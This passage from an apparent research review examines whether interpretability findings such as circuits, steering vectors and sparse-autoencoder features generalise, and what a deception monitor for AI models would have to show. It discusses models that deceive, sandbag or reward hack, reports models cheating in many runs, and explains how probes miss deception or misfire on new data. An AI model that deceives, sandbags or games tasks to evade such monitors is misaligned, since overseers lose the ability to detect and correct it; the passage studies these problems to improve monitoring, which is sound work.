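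Researchers measured those two scores for a single circuit in Qwen2.5 7B. The model had to remember which object was in which box. For example, a prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, then have the model complete a sentence about what box D contains. The circuit scored 0.93 on questions about the first object listed and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits found for one position transferred less well to positions further away, and they also overlapped less with the circuits found for those positions. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60 to 76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%.

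In all, the researchers made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of variants, counting each model separately, and treated a transfer as failed if faithfulness dropped by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
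| Identifying who received something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each pair involves two transfers, and 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. About three-quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so it strongly influences that figure. Circuits for repeated sequences transferred every time, perhaps because copying the token that came next last time is the same operation whatever the tokens are. Results also varied between models. On the box task, both circuits transferred in 19 of 51 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B but in only 9 of 50 in Qwen. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) discusses the separate problem of generalising about mechanisms from one model to another.

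When only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's. The seven pairs in which neither transfers are the clearest sign that a model uses different mechanisms for what people call one task. Even these circuits may look more different than they are, because the main tests kept only the top 5% of connections, and a shared connection could fall just below that cutoff in one circuit.

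High faithfulness on the original data wouldn't reveal such a mixture. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mix of addition and box questions and found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than the empty model, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might have concluded that the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks.

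Their remedy is to group the prompts before searching for circuits. They estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, cluster prompts that rely on similar connections, and find a separate circuit for each cluster. This separated different tasks cleanly. In four of the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two for random groups. On the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

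These groups could serve as the context labels in the reweighting formula for transporting an effect. But the researchers leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, and a prompt that triggers a mechanism absent from the original data wouldn't belong to any group.

### Steering effects that reverse

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples, such as answers that show a trait and answers that don't. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this method on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They added the vector at several strengths and measured how quickly the logit of the answer showing the trait rose, relative to the other answer's, as the strength increased. On some question sets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half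 of the questions, even though they came from the same source as the examples used to build it.

An average effect doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts, and its sign can change with the mix of prompts. If steering raises the difference in logits by 2 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and a researcher could fairly describe the vector as promoting the trait. If steering raises the difference on only 20% of the prompts in a new data set, by the same amounts as before, the average is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and the description is wrong for that data set.

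Part of the variation in the experiment came from the answer labels, which are irrelevant to the trait. Depending on the question set, many vectors worked better when the answer showing the trait was labelled "A", or better when it was labelled "B". The researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors, but this didn't prevent the problem. They could measure the effect separately for each label, but in many of the question sets, most of the variation had no known cause.

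Changing how the examples are written didn't make steering reliable either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt on 36 sets of questions. The vectors for the same trait often pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) reported in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that all seven types had the intended effect on average but often moved individual samples the wrong way. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way. When they don't, their average describes few of the examples.

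One possible response is to vary the edit with the prompt. A conventional steering vector is the same for every input, so *IDEEA* (2026) proposes matching each input's activations to clusters to determine the edit. This might make steering work more often, but a description of the feature would then have to specify which edit applies to which prompts.

### What predicts whether an effect recurs

Effects that are strong and consistent on the original prompts are more likely to appear on others. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, the vectors that had steered well before generally still did. Across question sets, the rank correlation between the old and new effects was 0.891 in Llama 2 7B and 0.694 in Qwen 1.5 14B, where 1 means an identical ranking. Both are far higher than the 0.24 for ablation effects in the bracket models, where disabling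 attention had barely affected accuracy on familiar strings. However, rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the steering effects, which were weaker on average after the change.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to tell in advance which vectors will work. Their best predictor compares the distance between the two groups of examples with the spread inside each group:

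SNR = ‖μ‖² / (spread of positive examples + spread of negative examples)

Here μ is the steering vector, and each spread is the total variance of the activations in that group. If μ has length 2 and each spread is 1, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If each spread is 8, the ratio is 4/16 = 0.25, and the average difference is a poor guide to any particular example.

Across six models and 38 data sets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well the vector steered. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true direction of the concept, the steering vector was closer to that direction when the ratio was higher. They tested each vector on held-out examples from the same data set, so applying the result to new kinds of prompts depends on the link that Tan and colleagues found. The ratio is calculated from observed activations alone, so it is another case where observation helps to predict the result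 of an intervention.

An edit's effect also depends on what the model would have done without it. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors carried over somewhat better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. The correlation was weak, but it is consistent with the function vector that could supply a missing task but not replace an explicit one. This is unfortunate because people often want to steer a model when it doesn't normally behave as they wish.

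Broad effects also seem to recur more readily than specific ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines several kinds of refusal, each with a different direction in activation space. Steering along any of these directions made the model refuse more often across data sets, including on harmless requests. So even if a researcher had found and tested a direction using only dangerous requests, the description "makes the model refuse" would carry over well to other prompts, unlike "makes the model refuse dangerous requests."

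### Simplifications fitted to familiar data

Researchers often describe an attention head by reducing its activations to a few main directions, looking at what those directions track, and assuming the rest is unimportant. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, checked this assumption by running models with the simplification in place.

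Researchers trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 different types in the right order. An attention head chooses which earlier bracket to match by comparing two lists of numbers, called keys and queries. The researchers simplified the model by keeping only the parts of these lists that lie along the main directions in the training data. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

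The main directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but missed finer detail that the model needed on harder strings. This can happen because a direction that accounts for little of the variation in familiar activations can still be essential to the answer. In one network from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping two main directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature was at chance with fewer than four.

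A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the attention head in the second of the model's two layers attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements, but did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Someone relying on it would overestimate the original model, and testing only on the new arrangements would not have revealed this.

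The gap also appeared in models trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was largest when the next word repeated an earlier one. With one attention head simplified, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of these words in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code. The models were small and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the experiments can't show how large the gap would be for a whole circuit in a modern language model.

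### A dictionary that fits new text poorly

An SAE is also a simplification of this kind, because its features are trained to reconstruct activations on a particular body of text. If new text produces activations along directions that these features cover badly, descriptions of the features can fail even though the language model hasn't changed.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on a direction that earlier research had found to control whether chat models refuse requests. In a small Qwen chat model, an SAE trained on general web text couldn't reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features, and its most relevant feature steered refusal less well than the direction itself. A new SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had better features for steering. The results are preliminary and concern one behaviour.

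Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain the problem geometrically. Imagine that the activations on web text all lie along one direction and that the dictionary has a single feature pointing that way. If the activations on financial filings lie along a direction 10 degrees away, the feature misses 3% of their squared length. At 30 degrees it misses 25%. With many directions, the researchers measure the mismatch as

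Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where each Π stands for the space spanned by the main directions of the new activations or of the dictionary. They prove that the part of the loss a better choice of directions could avoid grows roughly with Δ².

Their method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), first rotates the dictionary towards the main directions of the new activations, then adjusts each feature to reconstruct those activations better. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations. The table compares the original SAE dictionary with the adapted one. The reconstruction error is the change in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the real activations, so lower is better. The removal effect is a scaled measure of how far the model's logit falls without the 32 most important features, so higher is better.

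| Model and new text | Reconstruction error, original | Adapted | Removal effect, original | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recent web text | 0.0185 | 0.0011 | 0.796 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.0089 | 0.0037 | 0.667 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2, prompts that induce false answers | 0.0406 | 0.0017 | 1.134 | 1.303 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same prompts | 0.0652 | 0.0602 | 0.789 | 0.794 |

The improvement is large for GPT-2 and very small for Llama. It shows that the original dictionary could fit the new text better, but it doesn't measure how much of the reconstruction error the shift caused, because an SAE also reconstructs familiar text imperfectly.

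Aligning the directions isn't enough on its own. In a test on GPT-2 with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct a layer's output from its input, the rotation alone removed the mismatch completely but cut the removal effect from 0.74 to 0.44. Adjusting the features without the rotation raised it to 0.85, and doing both raised it to 0.96. So the overall fit to the new activations can be good even when individual features explain the output badly.

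GAE changes only the SAE's decoder, not the encoder that calculates feature activations. A deception monitor that reads a feature's activation would therefore give every transcript the same score before and after the adaptation, so GAE can't correct the monitor's false alarms or missed deceptions. GAE does change the feature's direction, so a description based on steering along the old direction may no longer be accurate.

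To change the readings, a developer would have to retrain the encoder, perhaps on transcripts like those the monitor will see. Retraining generally produces a different set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close match in the other version. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret. After retraining, the old "deception" feature may therefore have no counterpart, and the developer would have to find, describe and test a new one.

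## Does choosing causal features remove misleading cues from monitors?

A monitor can also fail on new text because it learned a spurious correlation, such as one between lies and talk of secrets. One proposed fix is to find the features that cause the monitor's answers and remove those irrelevant to what it is meant to detect. The best evidence that this can work comes from a classifier that predicts people's professions.

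### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier read activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, averaged over the whole biography. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

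The trained classifier had mostly learned gender. On balanced data, it agreed with the gender labels 87.4% of the time and with the profession labels 61.9% of the time. A perfect gender detector would agree with the gender labels every time and with the profession labels half the time, and a perfect profession detector would do the reverse.

The researchers' repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

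1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss on the training set, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Look at the text that activates each of these features and the words whose probabilities change without it, and judge whether the feature is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model reads a biography.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

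The effect in the first step is

effect = m(x | do(a := 0)) − m(x)

where x is a biography, a is the feature's activation and m is the classifier's loss. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effect with gradients at ten points between the feature's real value and zero. Using several points reduces the error that a single gradient makes on large edits.

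This step left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of those 55 was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née". The features they kept included one active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set, in percent. The last column is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

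| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Using similarity to 20 profession keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
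| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT was as accurate overall as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. This matters for monitors because a developer may have no data in which the misleading cue appears without the real target, or the target without the cue.

The causal ranking could not have achieved this alone, because gender features did cause the classifier's answers. Most of the features with large effects were ones the researchers wanted to remove. Under the theory of invariant prediction, the relation between an outcome and its causes should be stable. A feature that causes a classifier's answer may not have a stable relation to the outcome, because a classifier can rely on anything that worked in training. The ranking narrowed thousands of features down to 67, and people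 then interpreted those features to separate gender from profession.

The fourth row of the table helps to measure how much human judgement contributed. For that row, the researchers used gender labels to choose which 55 of the same 67 features to remove, taking those with the largest effects on gender accuracy in the balanced data. Overall accuracy was the same as with human judgement, but accuracy for the worst group was lower. Human judgement therefore did at least as well as a selection based on labels, which the method is meant to do without. However, any two sets of 55 features drawn from 67 share at least 43, so similar results were likely. Removing 55 features at random would have been a useful control, since a random set would share about 45 features on average with the set chosen by human judgement.

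The experiment also can't show which kind of description helped, because the researchers judged each feature using both its activating text and the effects of ablating it.

### Easier ways to remove the same cue

Gender is an unusually easy cue to remove from a biography. The post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that ten of the 55 features came from the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model uses any context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group.

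The post then tests a method that doesn't use features. It deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trains a new classifier on an early layer of Pythia. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The same method reached 86.5% on the later layer that Marks and colleagues used.

Deleting words is also an intervention, but on the text. It works when someone already knows the misleading cue and can list the words that carry it. Nobody could write such a list for the drama that surrounds lying in fiction, so SHIFT might be more useful for a deception monitor than it was here. The post similarly criticizes the choice of test and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

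Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and turned SHIFT into a test of SAE quality. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on the right labels − accuracy before)

By this measure, the original experiment scored (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining.

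In their version, the classifier reads the SAE's output directly, which makes the causal ranking very simple. A feature's effect on the classifier is

effect = (d · P)(ā₁ − ā₀)

where d is the feature's direction, P is the classifier's list of weights, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the feature's average activations on texts with and without the concept. Suppose that d · P is 0.5 and that a feature has an average activation of 4 on women's biographies and 0 on men's. Removing it narrows the gap between the two groups' average scores by exactly 0.5 × 4 = 2. Anyone with the recorded activations and the classifier's weights can calculate this without editing anything. When a linear probe reads the features themselves, then, causal ranking has no information that observation lacks. Interventions can add something only for features in earlier layers, whose effects have to pass through the rest of the model.

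Claude's judgements agreed only moderately with the researchers' own labels (0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, so both versions tend to give high scores to the same SAEs. This correlation doesn't show how much the judge's choices improve a classifier.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the benchmark that grew out of this work. On a standard SAE for Gemma 2 2B, removing ten features gave a score of 0.174, and removing 500 gave 0.351. Both scores are far below the 0.86 from the original experiment, although Marks and colleagues removed features from many places in the model, whereas the benchmark uses a single SAE.

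Chanin also found that the score can fall as an SAE trains, which would imply that training makes the SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, better SAEs tended to score lower when the benchmark removed many features. He advises against using the benchmark to compare SAEs. His audit suggests that the near-complete repair of the profession classifier isn't typical, though it doesn't refute SHIFT as a way to repair a classifier.

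### A relevant feature that stops responding

Removing misleading features helps only if those features cause the monitor to fail. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether they were the main cause of failure. They trained probes for 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, some on SAE features and others on raw activations. For eight of the tasks, they also tested the probes on a different kind of data, such as prompts translated into another language, and the SAE probes often did worse than the raw-activation probes.

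For three of those tasks, the researchers tried a repair similar to SHIFT. They took the eight features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and had a language model describe each one. A second model, OpenAI's o1, ranked the features by relevance, placing those that looked misleading at the bottom. The researchers then removed features, starting with the lowest-ranked.

Using one feature instead of eight raised the AUC-ROC on the new data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. In the third task it changed by 0.077, which the team calls an increase but interprets as evidence that the task needs all eight features. The gains were small compared with the losses from the shift, so the team concluded that misleading features were not the main reason for the failure.

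The task with the gain of 0.024 was to detect the phrase "living room" in a prompt. One feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC-ROC of 0.99, and its description, "mentions of living rooms", was clearly relevant. Its AUC-ROC was only 0.64 on the new data, which was in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and wasn't active at all on the French one.

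Kantamneni and colleagues chose their features by activation, so their work doesn't test causal selection, but causal selection probably wouldn't have helped. If a probe relied on this feature, the feature would have had a large causal effect on English prompts, and a person reading its description would have kept it. Even a steering experiment that worked equally well in both languages would have missed the problem, which is in how the text activates the feature. Fixing it requires *adding* a feature that responds to French, or training on French text.

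Pruning can also fail when a feature's description is inaccurate. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC-ROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A judge who trusted that description would have discarded the feature.

Still, feature descriptions sometimes expose a misleading cue. In a task of distinguishing AI-written from human text, one SAE feature had an AUC-ROC of 0.82 but seemed to be active mainly on full stops. The team then found in the data that AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while human texts more often ended in a space. They reached the same conclusion without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at the tokens where it scored highest.

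A probe's AUC-ROC on the new data can help identify which problem it has. If its features no longer activate, positive and negative examples get similar scores and the AUC-ROC moves towards 0.5. If the AUC-ROC is well below 0.5, the probe still responds to something related to the label but tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones, as would happen if a cue that used to accompany positive examples now accompanied negative ones.

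Some deception probes show the second pattern. The post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports tests on five models and three data sets. The probes had a mean AUC-ROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from their own data set, but averaged 0.468 in 30 tests on the other data sets. Eleven of the 30 scores were below 0.5, and those 11 must have averaged about 0.41 or less to bring the overall mean down to 0.468.

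In another post, *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different …*, probes scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The author suspects the answer format is the cause, since the training data was free dialogue and the sandbagging data was multiple-choice. A format shared by honest and deceptive answers would shift a linear probe's scores for all of them by about the same amount, without changing their order. The format could explain these results only if it also differed between honest and deceptive answers or changed how the probe responds to them.

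### Deception probes on a few components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined whether a failing deception probe has the right information available. They trained probes on one source, in which Llama 3.1 8B plays a role that may call for deception. They tested them on three targets: two about a model's reports of insider trading and one about sandbagging.

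The researchers kept the first 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. To find the ones that transfer, they started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved the probe's AUC-ROC on the target. They fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data, but used labelled examples from the target to choose the components. The search stopped after an average of 8 to 15 components, depending on the target.

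| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target itself, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the other insider-trading data set, where the model has to confirm or deny what it did, the role-play probe already reached 0.874, which left less room for improvement.

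The results suggest that misleading cues caused much of the failure here, unlike in the living-room task. The components that carry the right information were already present, and a probe trained on the same role-play data could use them once the others were removed. But selecting the components required target labels, so this result is an upper limit on what selection might achieve, not a method for unfamiliar data. A developer who has those labels could do slightly better by training on them directly.

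The team also tried choosing the components that the role-play probe relied on most. They ranked each component by the size of its weight times its standard deviation, which is how much the probe's score changes when the component moves by one standard deviation. In a linear probe, this ranks components by their causal effect on the monitor, as in the first step of SHIFT. The resulting probe transferred about as badly as the one that used every component. Choosing the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the *target* was also unreliable, and did worse than chance on sandbagging.

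Selecting components by reading their examples worked better. The researchers gave a language model the eight role-play examples at each extreme of a component, and it described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should generalise. No component scored above 6, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in both of two runs. A probe on these 19, selected without any target labels, reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. This was 78% and 25%, respectively, of the gain achieved by the search with target labels. The probe also outperformed probes on the 19 components with the most variance and on the 81 components that the language model had rejected.

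This is a success for activation-based descriptions, since the judge saw only examples and nobody intervened on the model. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they haven't ablated the selected components to check whether those components carry the contrasts described. They used only one model and one source of training data. An AUC-ROC of 0.662 on sandbagging would still be poor for a monitor.

### More varied training data and better probe design

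Instead of choosing among features, a developer can collect data in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and two colleagues proposed an influential version of this idea called last-layer retraining, in which they refitted only the final layer of a trained network on such data. The premise is that a network often contains the right features even when its last layer relies on the wrong ones, as in the deception experiment.

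A linear probe is a last layer on top of a fixed network, so training one on varied data applies the same principle. For example, the profession classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0% accuracy, practically the same as the 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining, and nobody had to inspect any features. SHIFT is useful when no balanced data exists. Marks and colleagues give the example of training a model on human approval, where behaviour that looks good to the overseer and behaviour that is good may receive exactly the same labels.

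More data won't fix a probe that combines its token scores badly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did poorly on long prompts. This can happen when a probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 5 per token and every other token scores 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.01 in a prompt of 10,000, even if the model represents the passage in exactly the same way.

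Neither a misleading feature nor a silent one is to blame in that example. One of the team's solutions, called MultiMax, uses the highest score in the prompt and not the average:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the processed activation at token j, and each v_h is a separate list of learned weights. In the example, the highest token score is 5 however long the prompt is. The team wanted a design that handles long prompts without training on them, because they found that training on long prompts costs more than ten times as much as training on short ones.

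The new probe designs improved results on long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues found that broad generalisation also required varied training data. Their training set included multi-turn conversations and harmless requests that resemble attacks. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has deployed probes informed by this work. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. The study concerns harmful requests from users, so it doesn't show that the same designs would detect deception by the model.

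*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) took the same approach to deception, training probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. The best probes detected sabotage by software agents in settings unlike the training data, with AUC-ROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. They slightly outperformed the best language models that read only the agents' actions.

Earlier lie detectors may have failed more because their training data lacked variety than because it consisted of lies the model didn't produce itself. Anthropic describes the hypothesis that detectors trained on such lies learn the wrong features. But Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on transcripts that didn't come from the models they probed, and the probes still worked on new settings.

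### Comparing causal and non-causal selection

To isolate the value of causal selection, researchers would have to choose features causally and non-causally from the same data, keep everything else the same, and test both sets on new data. The closest attempt is *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its method, CircuitLasso, finds relevant SAE features from recorded activations alone. It fits a regression that predicts the label from the features, using the same kind of penalty that makes an SAE sparse, so most features get a weight of zero. CircuitLasso roughly matched SHIFT on the same profession task with much less computation.

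The result suggests that the causal ranking in SHIFT was replaceable, at least on an easy task. Judgement is still needed, because when profession and gender coincide perfectly, neither a causal ranking nor a regression can show which of the two to use.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared removing features chosen by attribution, an estimate of their causal effect, with removing features chosen by correlation. It tested for stereotypes in Gemma 2 9B itself, not in a monitor, and neither method was better in every case. Removing features chosen by attribution reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names. Removing features chosen by correlation was more effective for bias related to education.

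| Study | How researchers chose features | Causal against non-causal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Effect on the classifier, then human judgement | No non-causal ranking of the same features |
| Yin and colleagues | Regression on recorded activations | Same task as SHIFT, but a different procedure |
| Shan and Mueller | Attribution or correlation | Direct comparison, but of the model's own bias |
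| Kantamneni and colleagues | Difference in activation, then a language model's judgement | No causal selection |
| Yoo and Skapars | Search with target labels, or a language model's judgement | No intervention on the language model |
| Kramár and colleagues | No selection of individual features | No comparison |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | No selection of individual features | No comparison |

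"Causal" also has two meanings in this research. SHIFT measures a feature's effect on the classifier, whereas Huang and colleagues located activations that affect the language model's own answer. Probes on those activations did better on altered prompts, though the activations also came from a different position in the prompt. A feature that helps produce a deceptive answer seems a better candidate for a monitor than one that only changes the monitor's score, because its connection to deception doesn't depend on how someone built the training set.

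The role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging data would make a good test of that idea. Researchers could choose the same number of features from one SAE in three ways: by their effect on whether the model answers deceptively in the role-plays, by how much their activation differs between honest and deceptive role-plays, and at random. They could then train the same kind of probe on each set and compare the results on the three targets. Repeating the comparison after a judge has removed irrelevant features from each set would separate the benefit of the causal ranking from the benefit of the judge's filtering, which the profession experiment could not do.

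## What a safety monitor would have to show

Suppose a developer finds that steering a feature changes whether a model lies in role-plays, and wants to use the feature as an alarm in deployment. To justify this, the developer has to connect the feature's effect in role-plays to the alarm's performance on real conversations, and any step in that argument could be wrong. Developers already set out some safety arguments step by step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, bases its assessment of the danger from misaligned models on eight separate claims, and expresses more confidence in some than in others.

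### Five premises

A causal case for the deception monitor needs all of these premises:

1. The feature is active when the model deceives someone, and seldom active otherwise.
2. The same is true of the conversations and tasks that the monitor will read in deployment.
3. In those settings, whether the model deceives depends on the feature.
4. The model has no other way to deceive there that leaves the feature inactive.
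5. A threshold chosen beforehand still separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones.

| Premise | What would support it | Does editing the feature help? |
|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to deception | Labelled deceptive and honest transcripts | No |
| It does so in deployment | Labelled transcripts from each setting | No |
| Deception depends on it there | Ablation and steering in each setting | Yes, in the settings tested |
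| No other route exists | A search for deceptions with the feature inactive, and ablation | Partly |
| The threshold holds | Error rates in each setting at a fixed threshold | No |

Editing the text can help test the first two premises. For instance, researchers can rewrite a transcript so that a lie becomes true and check whether the activation falls.

If the model really couldn't deceive anyone without the feature, the feature would have to be active in every deception, including kinds that nobody has seen:

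P(feature active | deception) = 1

The best reason to want a causal justification for a monitor is that it could provide evidence that the monitor won't miss deception, which is hard to test directly because deceptive transcripts are hard to find. It doesn't rule out false alarms, since the feature could also be active in thousands of honest stories about lying. The developer has to measure false alarms by observation, which is easier because honest transcripts are plentiful.

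Ablation can only partly establish that deception requires the feature. The developer needs deceptive transcripts to run it on, and as Joshi and colleagues argue, the result applies to the conditions tested. A weak activation might also produce a lie without reaching the alarm threshold. If the model still deceives after the ablation, it may be using a backup mechanism that normally does nothing, so the monitor might have caught the original lie. A more direct way to test whether the monitor misses deceptions is to look for ones in which the feature was inactive without any ablation.

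A monitor can also work when deception doesn't depend on the feature it tracks. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a detectable signal could be a "side product" of deception. A developer could therefore drop the premise that deception depends on the feature and rely on tests alone, but would then have less reason to expect the feature to be active in untested kinds of deception.

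There may also be no single feature for deception. Smith and colleagues compare this possibility to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The program needn't represent discovered attacks anywhere, because each one can come from a separate search for a good move. They expect the simpler, more reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. If a fifth of all deceptions don't involve the monitored feature and escape, a monitor that catches 95% of the rest catches only 76% overall.

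### From error rates to alarms

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common deception is. Let π be the share of transcripts that are deceptive, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest transcripts that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to a million transcripts, one in 1,000 of which is deceptive. The left column uses the error rates from the earlier example, and the right column uses hypothetical higher rates for new data.

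| | 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 60% detection, 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptions caught | 900 | 600 |
| Deceptions missed | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Precision | 8% | 2% |

Reviewers would read about 12 flagged transcripts for each real deception in the first case and 51 in the second. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick check, but not if it shuts down a customer's work. For half of the alarms to be correct when the monitor detects 90% of deceptions, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

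A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real deceptions and 5% of the false alarms, and the two checks make unrelated mistakes, 810 correct alarms and about 500 false ones remain, for a precision of 62%. Kramár and colleagues similarly combine their Gemini probes with a language model, which they consult only when the probe's score is uncertain.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are common. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports that three open models cheated on their tasks in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. If half of all runs involved cheating, 99% of the alarms from the monitor in the left column would be correct. Goodfire also mentions that Anthropic's investigation of some recent security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A 1% false-alarm rate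 on that many mostly honest transcripts would produce nearly five million false alarms.

The threshold can stop working even if the monitor still ranks transcripts perfectly well. Suppose that honest transcripts have scores with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the developer puts the threshold at their 99th percentile, 2.33. Deceptive transcripts have the same spread around a mean of 3.61, so the monitor catches 90% of them. Now suppose that a new document format changes every score by the same amount:

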